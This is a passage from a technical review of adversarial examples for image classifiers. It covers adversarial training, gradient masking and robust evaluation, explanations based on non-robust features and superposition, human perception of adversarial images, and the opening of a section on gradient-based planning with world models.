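| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, FGSM | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training, 7-step PGD | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training, 20-step PGD | 45.8% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about eight percentage points. The network also has to be large, because a boundary that separates whole neighbourhoods of images is more complicated than one that separates only the images. Small networks that could learn the task with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

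Seven PGD steps need seven forward and backward passes before the one that updates the weights, so training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. One-step training takes only about twice as much, but it is less reliable. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a one-step method with ten-step PGD on CIFAR-100. At ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 22.7% after one-step training and 23.8% after ten-step training. At ε = 32/255, it was 0% after one-step training and 4.1% after ten-step training.

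### How an evaluation can mislead

A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If Mądry and colleagues had stopped at seven PGD steps, they would have reported a figure four points too high. Some researchers instead prove a lower bound, but in 2020 networks with such guarantees were not yet competitive with adversarially trained ones on data like CIFAR-10 when large perturbations were allowed.

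Defensive distillation is an early example of a defence that seemed to work because the attacks failed. The defender trains one network with a softened softmax, then trains a second network to reproduce its output probabilities. This reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, because the second network's logits were so large that the attacks had no usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) that a standard attack succeeds on 96.4% of MNIST digits after scaling the logits down and making two other small changes. The three attacks in their longer paper succeeded every time.

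The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The correct class's logit has weight p − 1, where p is that class's probability, and every other logit has its own class's probability as its weight. If the correct class's logit is 12 above the next highest, each other class has a probability of at most about 0.000006. If the defence multiplies all the logits by 10, every image keeps its label, but the gap grows to 120 and the other probabilities fall below 10⁻⁵¹. These round to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic that networks normally use, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

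Researchers call this gradient masking. The network still has adversarial examples nearby, but its gradients don't lead to them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They describe three causes and a remedy for each.

- **Shattered gradients** come from operations without a useful derivative. If a defence rounds each pixel to a few brightness levels, the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass and treats its derivative as 1 in the backward pass, since rounding roughly reproduces its input.
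- **Stochastic gradients** come from random changes to the input or the network. A gradient from a single run mostly reflects that run's randomness, so the attacker averages over many runs. Athalye and colleagues call this expectation over transformation.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long internal loops, for example when a defence repeatedly adjusts an image before classifying it. The attacker optimises a different variable that produces only images the loop would leave unchanged.

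Athalye and colleagues used these methods to break six of the seven defences completely and one partially, staying within the budgets that the original papers had set. Accuracy fell to 5% or less for five of them, though Athalye and colleagues tested some defences without the adversarial training that their designers had combined with them. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy.

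Evaluations can also go wrong without gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that PGD with a fixed step size often stops improving after a few steps, so a large number of steps doesn't show that an attack is strong. Their version, APGD, starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. They also propose a loss that, for a correctly classified image, divides the difference between the top two logits by the difference between the first and third. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the logit scaling behind defensive distillation doesn't affect it.

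Croce and Hein built AutoAttack by combining two versions of APGD with an attack that seeks the smallest successful change and with Square Attack, a black-box search that needs no gradients. It needs no tuning, so defenders can't weaken it by choosing bad settings. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 networks the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommended it as a minimum test for any new defence.

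### Current robustness

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare robust image classifiers. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists some of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 entries as of March 2026, for attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. One classifies 88.7% of images correctly when they are unaltered and 66.1% under attack. Another is more accurate on unaltered images, at 93.7%, but slightly less accurate under attack, at 63.9%.

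The comparisons in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) imply that the leading networks of August 2024 had already done better, reaching about 73% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on CIFAR-100 at the same budget. The CIFAR-10 figure is a large improvement on the 45.8% of 2017. Still, AutoAttack can make the best of these CIFAR-10 networks misclassify more than a quarter of the images by changing each colour value by no more than 3% of its range.

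The usual L∞ budget on ImageNet is half as large, at 4/255. With this budget, the robust networks plotted in *VanillaBench* (2026) have a robust accuracy of 26% to 64%, and their accuracy on unaltered images is 50% to 84%. In the paper's comparisons between networks of the same architecture, the robust ones are substantially less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary ones.

### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

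Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed to match these results without adversarial training. Their defence gives the network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and changes of colour. It then combines predictions from several layers of the network, because they found that an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often doesn't change the predictions from the middle layers.

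A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so no single layer can dominate. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores and takes the third-highest result for each class, so an attacker who completely fools one layer gains little.

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, they reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Adding some adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, which would have been records. As further evidence, they found that when they optimised images against their network, the changes looked like parts of the target class instead of noise. They proposed that a network whose adversarial changes make sense to people will also be robust. Fort later used the same multi-resolution idea in Direct Ascent Synthesis.

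Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked it with methods that already existed. They added the improvements one at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
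| The same, optimised with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues' best combination of attacks reduced accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. One improvement was to remove CrossMax during optimisation. They optimised the images against a version of the network that averaged the layers' scores, then tested them on the full defence. These images lowered accuracy more than images optimised against the full defence. CrossMax had kept the optimiser from finding some adversarial examples, probably because the scores it selects keep changing as the image changes.

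The re-evaluation used only 100 test images, so its figures could be off by a few percentage points. It also used smaller networks, because the original paper's best ones were not public, and did not test the version with adversarial training. These limitations don't come close to explaining a fall from 62% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the sensible-looking changes were real but not evidence of robustness. An earlier defence, ME-Net, had also produced sensible-looking changes without being robust.

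The attackers also made a mistake. In the first version of their report, they ran several attacks in sequence and applied the limit to each attack's change from the previous attack's output, not from the original image, so the total change could be up to ten times the limit. Fort found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original photographs and the original defence. Anyone who publishes an attack could do the same with little effort.

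### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make a reader suspect masked gradients.

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one. PGD can do everything that FGSM does and more, so if FGSM wins, PGD is probably stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. The white-box attacker has strictly more information and should never do worse.
- An attack without a budget fails on some images. With a large enough change, an attacker could turn every photograph into the same grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.
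- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget hardly increases the attack's success.

The results table for the adversarially trained network of 2017 covers only some of the signs of gradient masking, and the network shows none of those. PGD fooled it more often than FGSM, more steps worked better than fewer, and white-box attacks worked better than attacks prepared on other networks.

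A defence can pass some of these tests and still mask its gradients. Unlimited attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere" succeeded, and even produced recognisable animals, but attacks within the budget got stuck. Zhang and colleagues used two further checks. They plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice around an image and found a spiky surface, which became much smoother when they fixed or averaged out the randomness. They also retrained the network's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack again. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any claim about the defence.

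The designers of a defence know best which part of it might block an optimiser. They can remove that part, attack what is left, and test the resulting images on the complete defence. AutoAttack doesn't include this step because it runs the same attacks on every network.

### Transfer and physical tests

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that those made for one network also fool another. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST, their adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for their ordinary network, which misclassified 40.9% of those made for the adversarially trained one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the adversarially trained network had 86.0% accuracy on PGD examples made for an ordinary copy of itself, but only 64.2% on those made for another adversarially trained copy. Both figures are well above its 45.8% accuracy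 under direct attack, so testing only with transferred examples makes a network look much safer than it is. Attackers can improve transfer by making examples that the first network misclassifies with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner did this by raising κ in their attack on an ordinary network, and the resulting images also fooled a defensively distilled one.

All these tests feed exact pixel values to the network. A physical attacker has to alter an object that a camera then photographs in unknown lighting and from an unknown distance and angle. Carlini and Wagner cite work by Kurakin and colleagues in which adversarial examples still worked after being photographed. An attacker can make this more likely by averaging the gradient over many simulated views, as with a randomised defence. Robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 is a poor guide to the risk of physical attacks, because someone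 who puts a sticker on a road sign can change a few pixels by much more than that budget allows.

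## What adversarial examples show about learned features

A successful attack shows that a classifier is sensitive to some small change in its input, but not why. The sensitivity may be an accident of training that a better network would avoid, or the classifier may have learned a real pattern in photographs that people can't see. Researchers have proposed several explanations, four of which lead us to expect different results.

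| Explanation | Supposed cause | What we should then find |
|---|---|---|
| Local linearity | Near any image the output is almost linear, so many tiny changes add up | Less linear networks are harder to fool |
| Non-robust features | Photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the class, and networks learn them | A network can learn the classes from adversarial changes alone |
| Dimpled manifold | The boundary between classes runs very close to all the training images | Attacks that have to keep the image realistic need much larger changes |
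| Interference | A layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature disturbs others | Attacks follow the pattern of overlaps, and networks with the same pattern share attacks |

### Linearity and dimples

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation rests on the arithmetic in the previous section, which shows why a sensitive classifier is easy to fool, but not why training makes classifiers sensitive to patterns that people ignore. Evidence also counts against the prediction about linearity. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that some adversarial examples violate the linear approximation, and that less linear classifiers are no more robust.

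Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, so photographs occupy only a thin, curved sheet (a manifold) within the space of all possible images. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training first brings the boundary between classes very close to this sheet, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side. Under this model, a small change that moves an image off the sheet carries it across the boundary. The change looks like noise because it leads away from realistic images. In their experiments, attacks confined to the sheet needed much larger changes than ordinary attacks.

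On this view, an adversarial change that makes a network classify an image of a cat as a deer need not contain anything typical of deer. Ilyas and colleagues claim that such changes do contain features typical of the new class, and they tested this by training a new network on images altered in this way.

### Training a network on adversarial examples

For two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f of the image, scaled to have an average of zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that

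E[y·f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A feature is useful but non-robust if it predicts the label on unmodified inputs but a small change to the input can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, including non-robust ones.

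The experiment on CIFAR-10 went as follows.

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph. One version picks the target at random. The other always takes the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Use PGD to change the photograph until the classifier gives the target class, with an L2 budget of 0.5. A person still sees a cat.
4. Save the changed photograph with the target class as its label.
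5. Train a new network from scratch on these photographs and labels.
6. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine kinds of animal. The new networks had the following accuracies on unaltered photographs:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
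|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The next-class result is more surprising, because that network never saw a cat labelled "cat". If it had learned from what people see in the pictures, it would have called every cat a deer. It called many of them cats, so it must have learned what cats look like from the tiny changes that made the first classifier label photographs of birds as cats. If those changes had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, learning them would not have helped with ordinary photographs.

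A companion experiment removed non-robust features instead. For each training photograph, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated photograph and changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the training photograph in the layer just before the output of an adversarially trained network. They then trained a network in the ordinary way on the resulting images. It classified 85.4% of unaltered test photographs correctly, and 48.2% under attacks with an L2 budget of 0.25. Under the same attacks, ordinary training on the original photographs gave 4.5% accuracy and adversarial training gave 82.5%. Filtering the data therefore gave only part of the benefit of adversarial training, but both ordinary runs used the same training method, so at least some of the vulnerability must come from the data.

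Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same faint patterns, so changing those patterns can fool both. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on next-class data made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this data.

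### Could visible features have leaked in?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised the most serious objection to the random-target version. A new network could learn robust features, such as the ordinary, visible difference between cats and dogs, because the attack creates a faint correlation between them and the random labels. Suppose that a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can move it by 0.1. At first, the feature doesn't predict the random labels. The attack then moves it towards "cat" in every image labelled "cat" and towards "dog" in every image labelled "dog", so its average becomes 0.1 for the first group and −0.1 for the second.

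Goh measured the leakage by training a linear model on the random-target images, using only ten robust features taken from a linear classifier. The model classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which seems to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leakage is a larger share of the total than Goh's comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound, since more complicated robust features might leak more.

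The next-class version is a control. With only these two classes, the attack lowers the feature's value for a cat labelled "dog" from 1 to 0.9, so the feature still indicates "cat", and a network that learns from it will misclassify ordinary photographs. Goh's robust features gave 6.8% accuracy on this version, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the next-class version partly for this reason.

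Another check in the original paper tests whether a network trained on the next-class data learns more from the faint changes or from the visible content. The network gave the correct class for 43.7% of ordinary photographs and the next class for 16.2%, so it had mostly learned from the faint changes. When the changes came from attacking an adversarially trained network, a new network trained on the images gave the correct class for only 5.8% of photographs and the next class for 65.5%. An adversarially trained network makes little use of non-robust features, so attacking it adds few of them to the images, and the new network learned from the visible content.

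The control answers Goh's objection well, but it doesn't prove that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing about ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to rule out such bugs. They claim that fixing the bugs would leave the useful but fragile features in place.

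Some researchers also doubt how useful these features are. Eric Wallace suggested that the new network simply copies the old one, whose predictions supplied the labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment works across different network designs, so the new network must be copying features, as they had claimed, rather than weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter definition, under which a feature is truly useful only if it also helps with ways of learning other than training on labelled examples. Shamir and colleagues argue that dimples in the boundary can also explain why training on wrongly labelled images works. The experiment shows that the changes are not always meaningless noise, but researchers still disagree about what the changes contain.

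### Features that share directions

Non-robust features are patterns in the data, but a newer explanation of adversarial examples is based on how a network stores what it has learned. If a layer has 512 dimensions and represents thousands of features, their directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so raising one feature also raises or lowers others a little. Researchers call this arrangement superposition and its side effects interference. Interference does little harm on natural inputs, where only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together.

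A made-up example shows how. An input lists the evidence for four classes, x₁ to x₄, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network has to squeeze the four numbers into two,

h₁ = x₁ − x₃ and h₂ = x₂ − x₄,

and gives the classes the scores h₁, h₂, −h₁ and −h₂. For the input (0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2), the first two scores are 0.5 and 0.3, so the network correctly chooses class 1. An attacker now changes every number by 0.06, to (0.64, 0.56, 0.26, 0.14). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the scores are 0.38 and 0.42, so the network chooses class 2. Half of the effect comes from the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which should have no bearing on the choice between 1 and 2. A network with four hidden numbers could keep the classes separate and would still choose class 1.

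Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on networks of this kind. If W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions that the network uses to score the current class and the target class, the best change under an L2 budget is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The changes that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those given by this formula, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

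In this explanation, how often attacks transfer between networks depends on the training data. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data contained strong correlations, all the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

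The results for real images are more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. Across all successful attacks, the predicted and actual effects on the uninvolved classes correlated at 0.89, but this network classified only 58.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on that network, so overlaps between the output classes can't be the main reason they work. Overlaps in earlier layers might be, but the main experiments didn't measure those. Strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, raised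 the correlation to 0.79 without any narrow layer, because it made the network use fewer dimensions.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that interference between features that share dimensions may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. It builds on *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that small networks become more vulnerable to attack as they pack in more features per dimension, but left open how far this applies in practice. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to reproduce 100 features from 20 hidden units. When the features were rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing.

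Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a full-sized network, so their test on ResNet-18, an image classifier, is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary and adversarially trained versions. The autoencoders reproduced the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as unaltered images in the last group of layers. Both findings fit the theory, but Ilyas and colleagues could also have predicted the first. If adversarial training makes a network discard thousands of fragile features, fewer features remain for the autoencoder to reproduce, whether or not interference made the discarded ones fragile.

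The two explanations are compatible. The data may contain faint but useful patterns, and a network with too few dimensions may store them in overlapping directions. A decisive test would have to reduce this overlap in a large classifier without changing which features it uses, then measure its robust accuracy.

### Why adversarially trained networks give recognisable images

Gradient ascent on the input pixels of an adversarially trained classifier can produce a recognisable object without the priors that an ordinary classifier needs. Ilyas and colleagues explain the difference with an exactly solvable model in which each class is a normal distribution.

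Suppose images of two classes differ in two measurable properties. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The second averages only 0.1 and −0.1, but its variance is 0.0025, so its standard deviation is 0.05. The second property is fainter but more reliable, because each class's average is two standard deviations from the midpoint instead of one. The most accurate linear classifier weights each property by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40, and is right about 99% of the time. For an average image of the first class, the weighted sum is 1·1 + 40·0.1 = 5. Lowering the second property by 0.2, a barely visible change, makes the sum 1·1 − 40·0.1 = −3, and the change of sign reverses the classifier's answer.

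Adversarial training with an L2 budget has the same effect in this model as replacing each variance σ² with

½σ² + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. With λ = 1, the variances become about 2.62 and 1.05, and the weights become 0.38 and 0.095. The change that reversed the answer before now lowers the score only from 0.39 to 0.37. The price is accuracy, which falls to about 85%, because the classifier now largely ignores its most reliable evidence.

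The weights are also the input gradient. For the ordinary classifier, the gradient is at 83 degrees to the line joining the two class averages, so gradient ascent changes almost nothing except the faint property. For the adversarially trained classifier, the angle is 8 degrees, so gradient ascent moves an image of one class almost straight towards the other.

Real networks behave in a similar way. Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until the network's activations matched those for a chosen photograph. With an adversarially trained network, the result resembled the photograph. With an ordinary network it did not, yet a new network trained on these unrecognisable images classified 45.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom and colleagues also recovered recognisable images from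 the activations of adversarially trained networks. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar and colleagues generated objects and filled in missing parts of photographs by running PGD on a single adversarially trained classifier.

It also helps to compare individual layers. Style transfer is a form of input optimisation that redraws one picture with the textures of another. It works with VGG, an older classifier, and fails with an ordinary ResNet. Engstrom and colleagues measured the fragility of a layer f as

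R(f) = E[max ‖f(x′) − f(x₁)‖] / E[‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖],

where x′ is any image within a small distance of x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are two random photographs. A low value means that small changes to an image alter the layer's activations much less than switching to another photograph does. VGG's first few layers were almost as robust by this measure as those of an adversarially trained ResNet, and they gave good results. Its later, more fragile layers failed when used alone. Whether input optimisation gives a sensible picture therefore depends on the robustness of the layers that the gradient passes through, and adversarial training is one way to get it.

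This is a problem for feature visualisation. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the priors used to make visualisations of ordinary networks more meaningful hide features that those networks use. A smooth picture of a dog's head may show part of what a unit detects but leave out high-frequency patterns that excite it just as much. Visualising an adversarially trained network avoids this problem, but the picture then shows that network's features, which differ from those of the ordinary network.

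### Can people read adversarial images?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, reported that people can guess how a classifier labels a meaningless image, which they should be unable to do if ordinary classifiers rely on patterns that people can't see. Most of the images came from an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to an image and keeps those that raise a classifier's confidence in a label. The search produced abstract shapes and textures that the classifier labelled with great confidence. In one experiment, participants chose a label for each of 48 images from a list of 48 labels, and around 90% of participants agreed with the classifier more often than chance.

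In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found a much weaker effect. The 90% is the share of participants who matched the classifier on at least two of the 48 images, plus half of those who matched it on one. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the classifier. The average participant matched it on about 10% of images, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them. Some of the matches were easy, such as the image for "chainlink fence", which looked like one.

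They then ran new experiments, two of which varied the wrong answers participants could choose. For an image with a glowing orange curve, which the classifier called a volcano, the options were a volcano, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. With similar-looking alternatives like these, agreement with the classifier was 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. Another experiment used images that at least nine out of ten networks classified alike, and agreement was slightly below chance when the alternatives looked similar. For noise-like images made with a standard attack, people did no better than chance on any image.

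Choosing from a short list can show that an image contains some cue that people also notice, such as a colour or a repeated shape, but not that people would recognise the object, because one cue may be enough to eliminate the other answers. Dujmović and colleagues' lists have the opposite bias, since they picked alternatives that shared the most obvious cue. Still, the classifiers were over 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available, so if they were really similar to human vision, people should have picked the same label over three well-chosen alternatives.

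People may still be slightly sensitive to the small changes used in ordinary adversarial examples. Dujmović and colleagues describe work by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), who showed people altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds. An adversarial change from cat towards dog made people a little more likely to answer "dog", and accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, gave people more time and asked them to choose between two altered versions of a picture, for example by picking the one that looked more like a cat. The changes biased their choices in the same direction as the network's. A forced choice can reveal whether people are sensitive to these patterns at all, but the small bias it detects is a much weaker effect than misidentifying an object outright,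 such as mistaking an elephant for a clock.

### Metamers and monkey neurons

Another approach is to look for different inputs that a network treats as the same. Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, changed an input until it produced the same response in a chosen layer as a natural image or sound. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different lights that look the same colour. People often could not recognise metamers made from late layers. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less reliably than the networks did.

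A person's failure to recognise a metamer is more informative than a failure in the labelling experiments. If a network and a person ignored the same differences between images, the person should recognise the metamer as easily as the original. An unrecognisable metamer therefore proves that the network ignores something the person needs. Recognising the metamer would prove less, because the network and the person might still differ on untested images.

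In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) tested optimised images on macaque monkeys. They fitted a network to predict the activity of neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, then optimised images to make the network predict very high activity. When they showed the monkeys these images, many of the recorded neurons responded more strongly than they had to any of the natural images tested. The method also had some success in exciting one chosen group of neurons while keeping the activity of neighbouring neurons low.

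Testing optimised images on a monkey's neurons is demanding, because an optimiser readily finds inputs where the model's prediction is too high, and those would have failed in the monkey. The success shows that the network had captured some of what drives these V4 neurons, even for images unlike the ones used to fit it. It does not show what the monkeys saw, and a network can predict V4 responses well while its later layers classify images in a way that no animal does.

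### Signal, noise or artefact

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, suggests that some non-robust features are artefacts, patterns that arise from the interaction between the world and the method of processing it. The debate over these features usually assumes that they are either real properties of the objects or meaningless noise. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates where the sun is, but there is no flare in the scene. Buckner's own example is a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave him a visual migraine as he cycled. During that period, the jagged shapes in his vision perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, though they were not a property of it.

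An artefact can therefore pass the test that Ilyas and colleagues used. If convolution and pooling turn some faint regularity in cat photographs into a stable pattern of activations, a second network with similar layers will learn the same pattern and use it to recognise ordinary cats. Relying on the pattern isn't exactly an error, because the predictions are correct, but there is a danger of misinterpreting it, as a viewer might mistake a lens flare for an object in the sky. Buckner also warns against dismissing a feature just because people can't perceive it. Some birds see colours in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us, and those colours affect their choice of mates.

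To tell the two apart, Buckner first suggests sorting non-robust features into kinds and finding out what produces each. Goh (2019) had begun this work in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. One of Goh's two kinds combines a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one, and a network would lose nothing by using the robust part alone. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this kind can't explain their result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part. The robust part would stay attached to the wrong label, and the new network would fail on ordinary photographs.

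Buckner's second suggestion is to look for the same feature with very different methods. Transfer between networks is weak evidence by this standard, because most of the networks in these experiments process images in much the same way. The third is to intervene. Treating the migraine would have changed nothing about the forest, which shows that the aura was an artefact. This test is hard to apply to photographs, because editing the pixels never changes the animal. It suits sciences in which researchers can act on the thing itself. If a network predicts how a protein folds from a pattern too complicated for people to understand, biochemists can alter the molecule to change that pattern and see whether it folds differently.

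## Planning by gradient descent on actions

In planning, the inputs being optimised are the actions fed to a world model, rather than pixels or words. The idea is older than learned world models. *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions* (Henaff, Whitney and LeCun, 2017) traces it to the 1960s, when engineers planned flight paths by backpropagating through known equations of motion.

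### The objective and the loop

Many recent planners get their information from camera images. An encoder turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state z, and the world model f works with these latent states:

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ).

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model called DINO-WM, whose encoder is a frozen, general-purpose image network. Training adjusts the predictor f on recorded trajectories to reduce the squared distance between the predicted next state and the encoding of the actual next image. Training therefore covers only one-step predictions and recorded actions.

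To set a task, the user supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into z_goal. The planner then looks for H actions that minimise

L(a₁, …, a_H) = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖²,

where ẑ is the state that the model predicts after all H actions. H is called the horizon. The loop is short:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Draw a first sequence of H actions at random.
3. Apply f to the current state and the first action, then to the predicted state and the second action, and so on to the end. This is called a rollout.
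4. Compute L.
5. Backpropagate from L through all H copies of f to get the gradient for every action.
6. Subtract a small multiple of the gradient from the actions, and return to step 3.

Agrawal and colleagues take 100 steps with the Adam optimiser. In their simulated tasks, the horizon is five applications of the model, each covering five simulator time steps on most tasks.

### An example with three actions

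Suppose that the state is a single number, the model is z′ = z + a, the start is 0 and the goal is 3. The plan has three actions, all 0 at first. The predicted final state is the sum of the actions, so

L = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 3)² = 9.

The derivative with respect to each action is 2(0 − 3) = −6. With a step size of 0.1, each action rises to 0.6, the predicted final state is 1.8, and L falls to 1.44. At the next step the derivative is −2.4, the actions rise to 0.84, and L falls to 0.23. Each step removes 60% of the remaining distance, so the plan approaches (1, 1, 1).

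Many other plans reach the goal exactly, including (3, 0, 0) and (10, −10, 3). Gradient descent finds (1, 1, 1) because all three actions start at the same value and always change by the same amount. From a different start it would find a different plan, which could include violent movements because L does not penalise them.

The right step size depends on the horizon, even in a model this simple. With H actions, one gradient step multiplies the remaining distance to the goal by 1 − 0.2H. With five actions, the plan reaches the goal in one step. With ten, it overshoots to 6, returns to 0, and keeps alternating between the two. With more than ten, the error grows at each step.

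### Replanning after a few actions

Errors in the model add up over a rollout, so planners rarely carry out a whole plan without checking the actual state along the way. In model predictive control (MPC), the planner optimises H actions, carries out only the first K, observes the new state, and plans again from there. Agrawal and colleagues use K = 1.

In the example, suppose the real system moves only 0.8 for each unit of action. The plan (1, 1, 1) then ends at 2.4. If the planner instead receives an observation after each action, it changes the two remaining actions to 1.1 each when the system reaches 0.8. The system then reaches 1.68, so the planner sets the last action to 1.32, and the system ends at about 2.74. The model is just as inaccurate as before, but replanning from new observations has removed more than half of the error in the final position.

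Replanning multiplies the computation, so planners commonly start each optimisation from the previous plan. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) shifts the previous plan forward by one step and fills the empty place at the end with zeros. MPC also can't correct an irreversible mistake, such as a first action that pushes an object into a corner from which the robot can't retrieve it.

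### Comparison with the cross-entropy method

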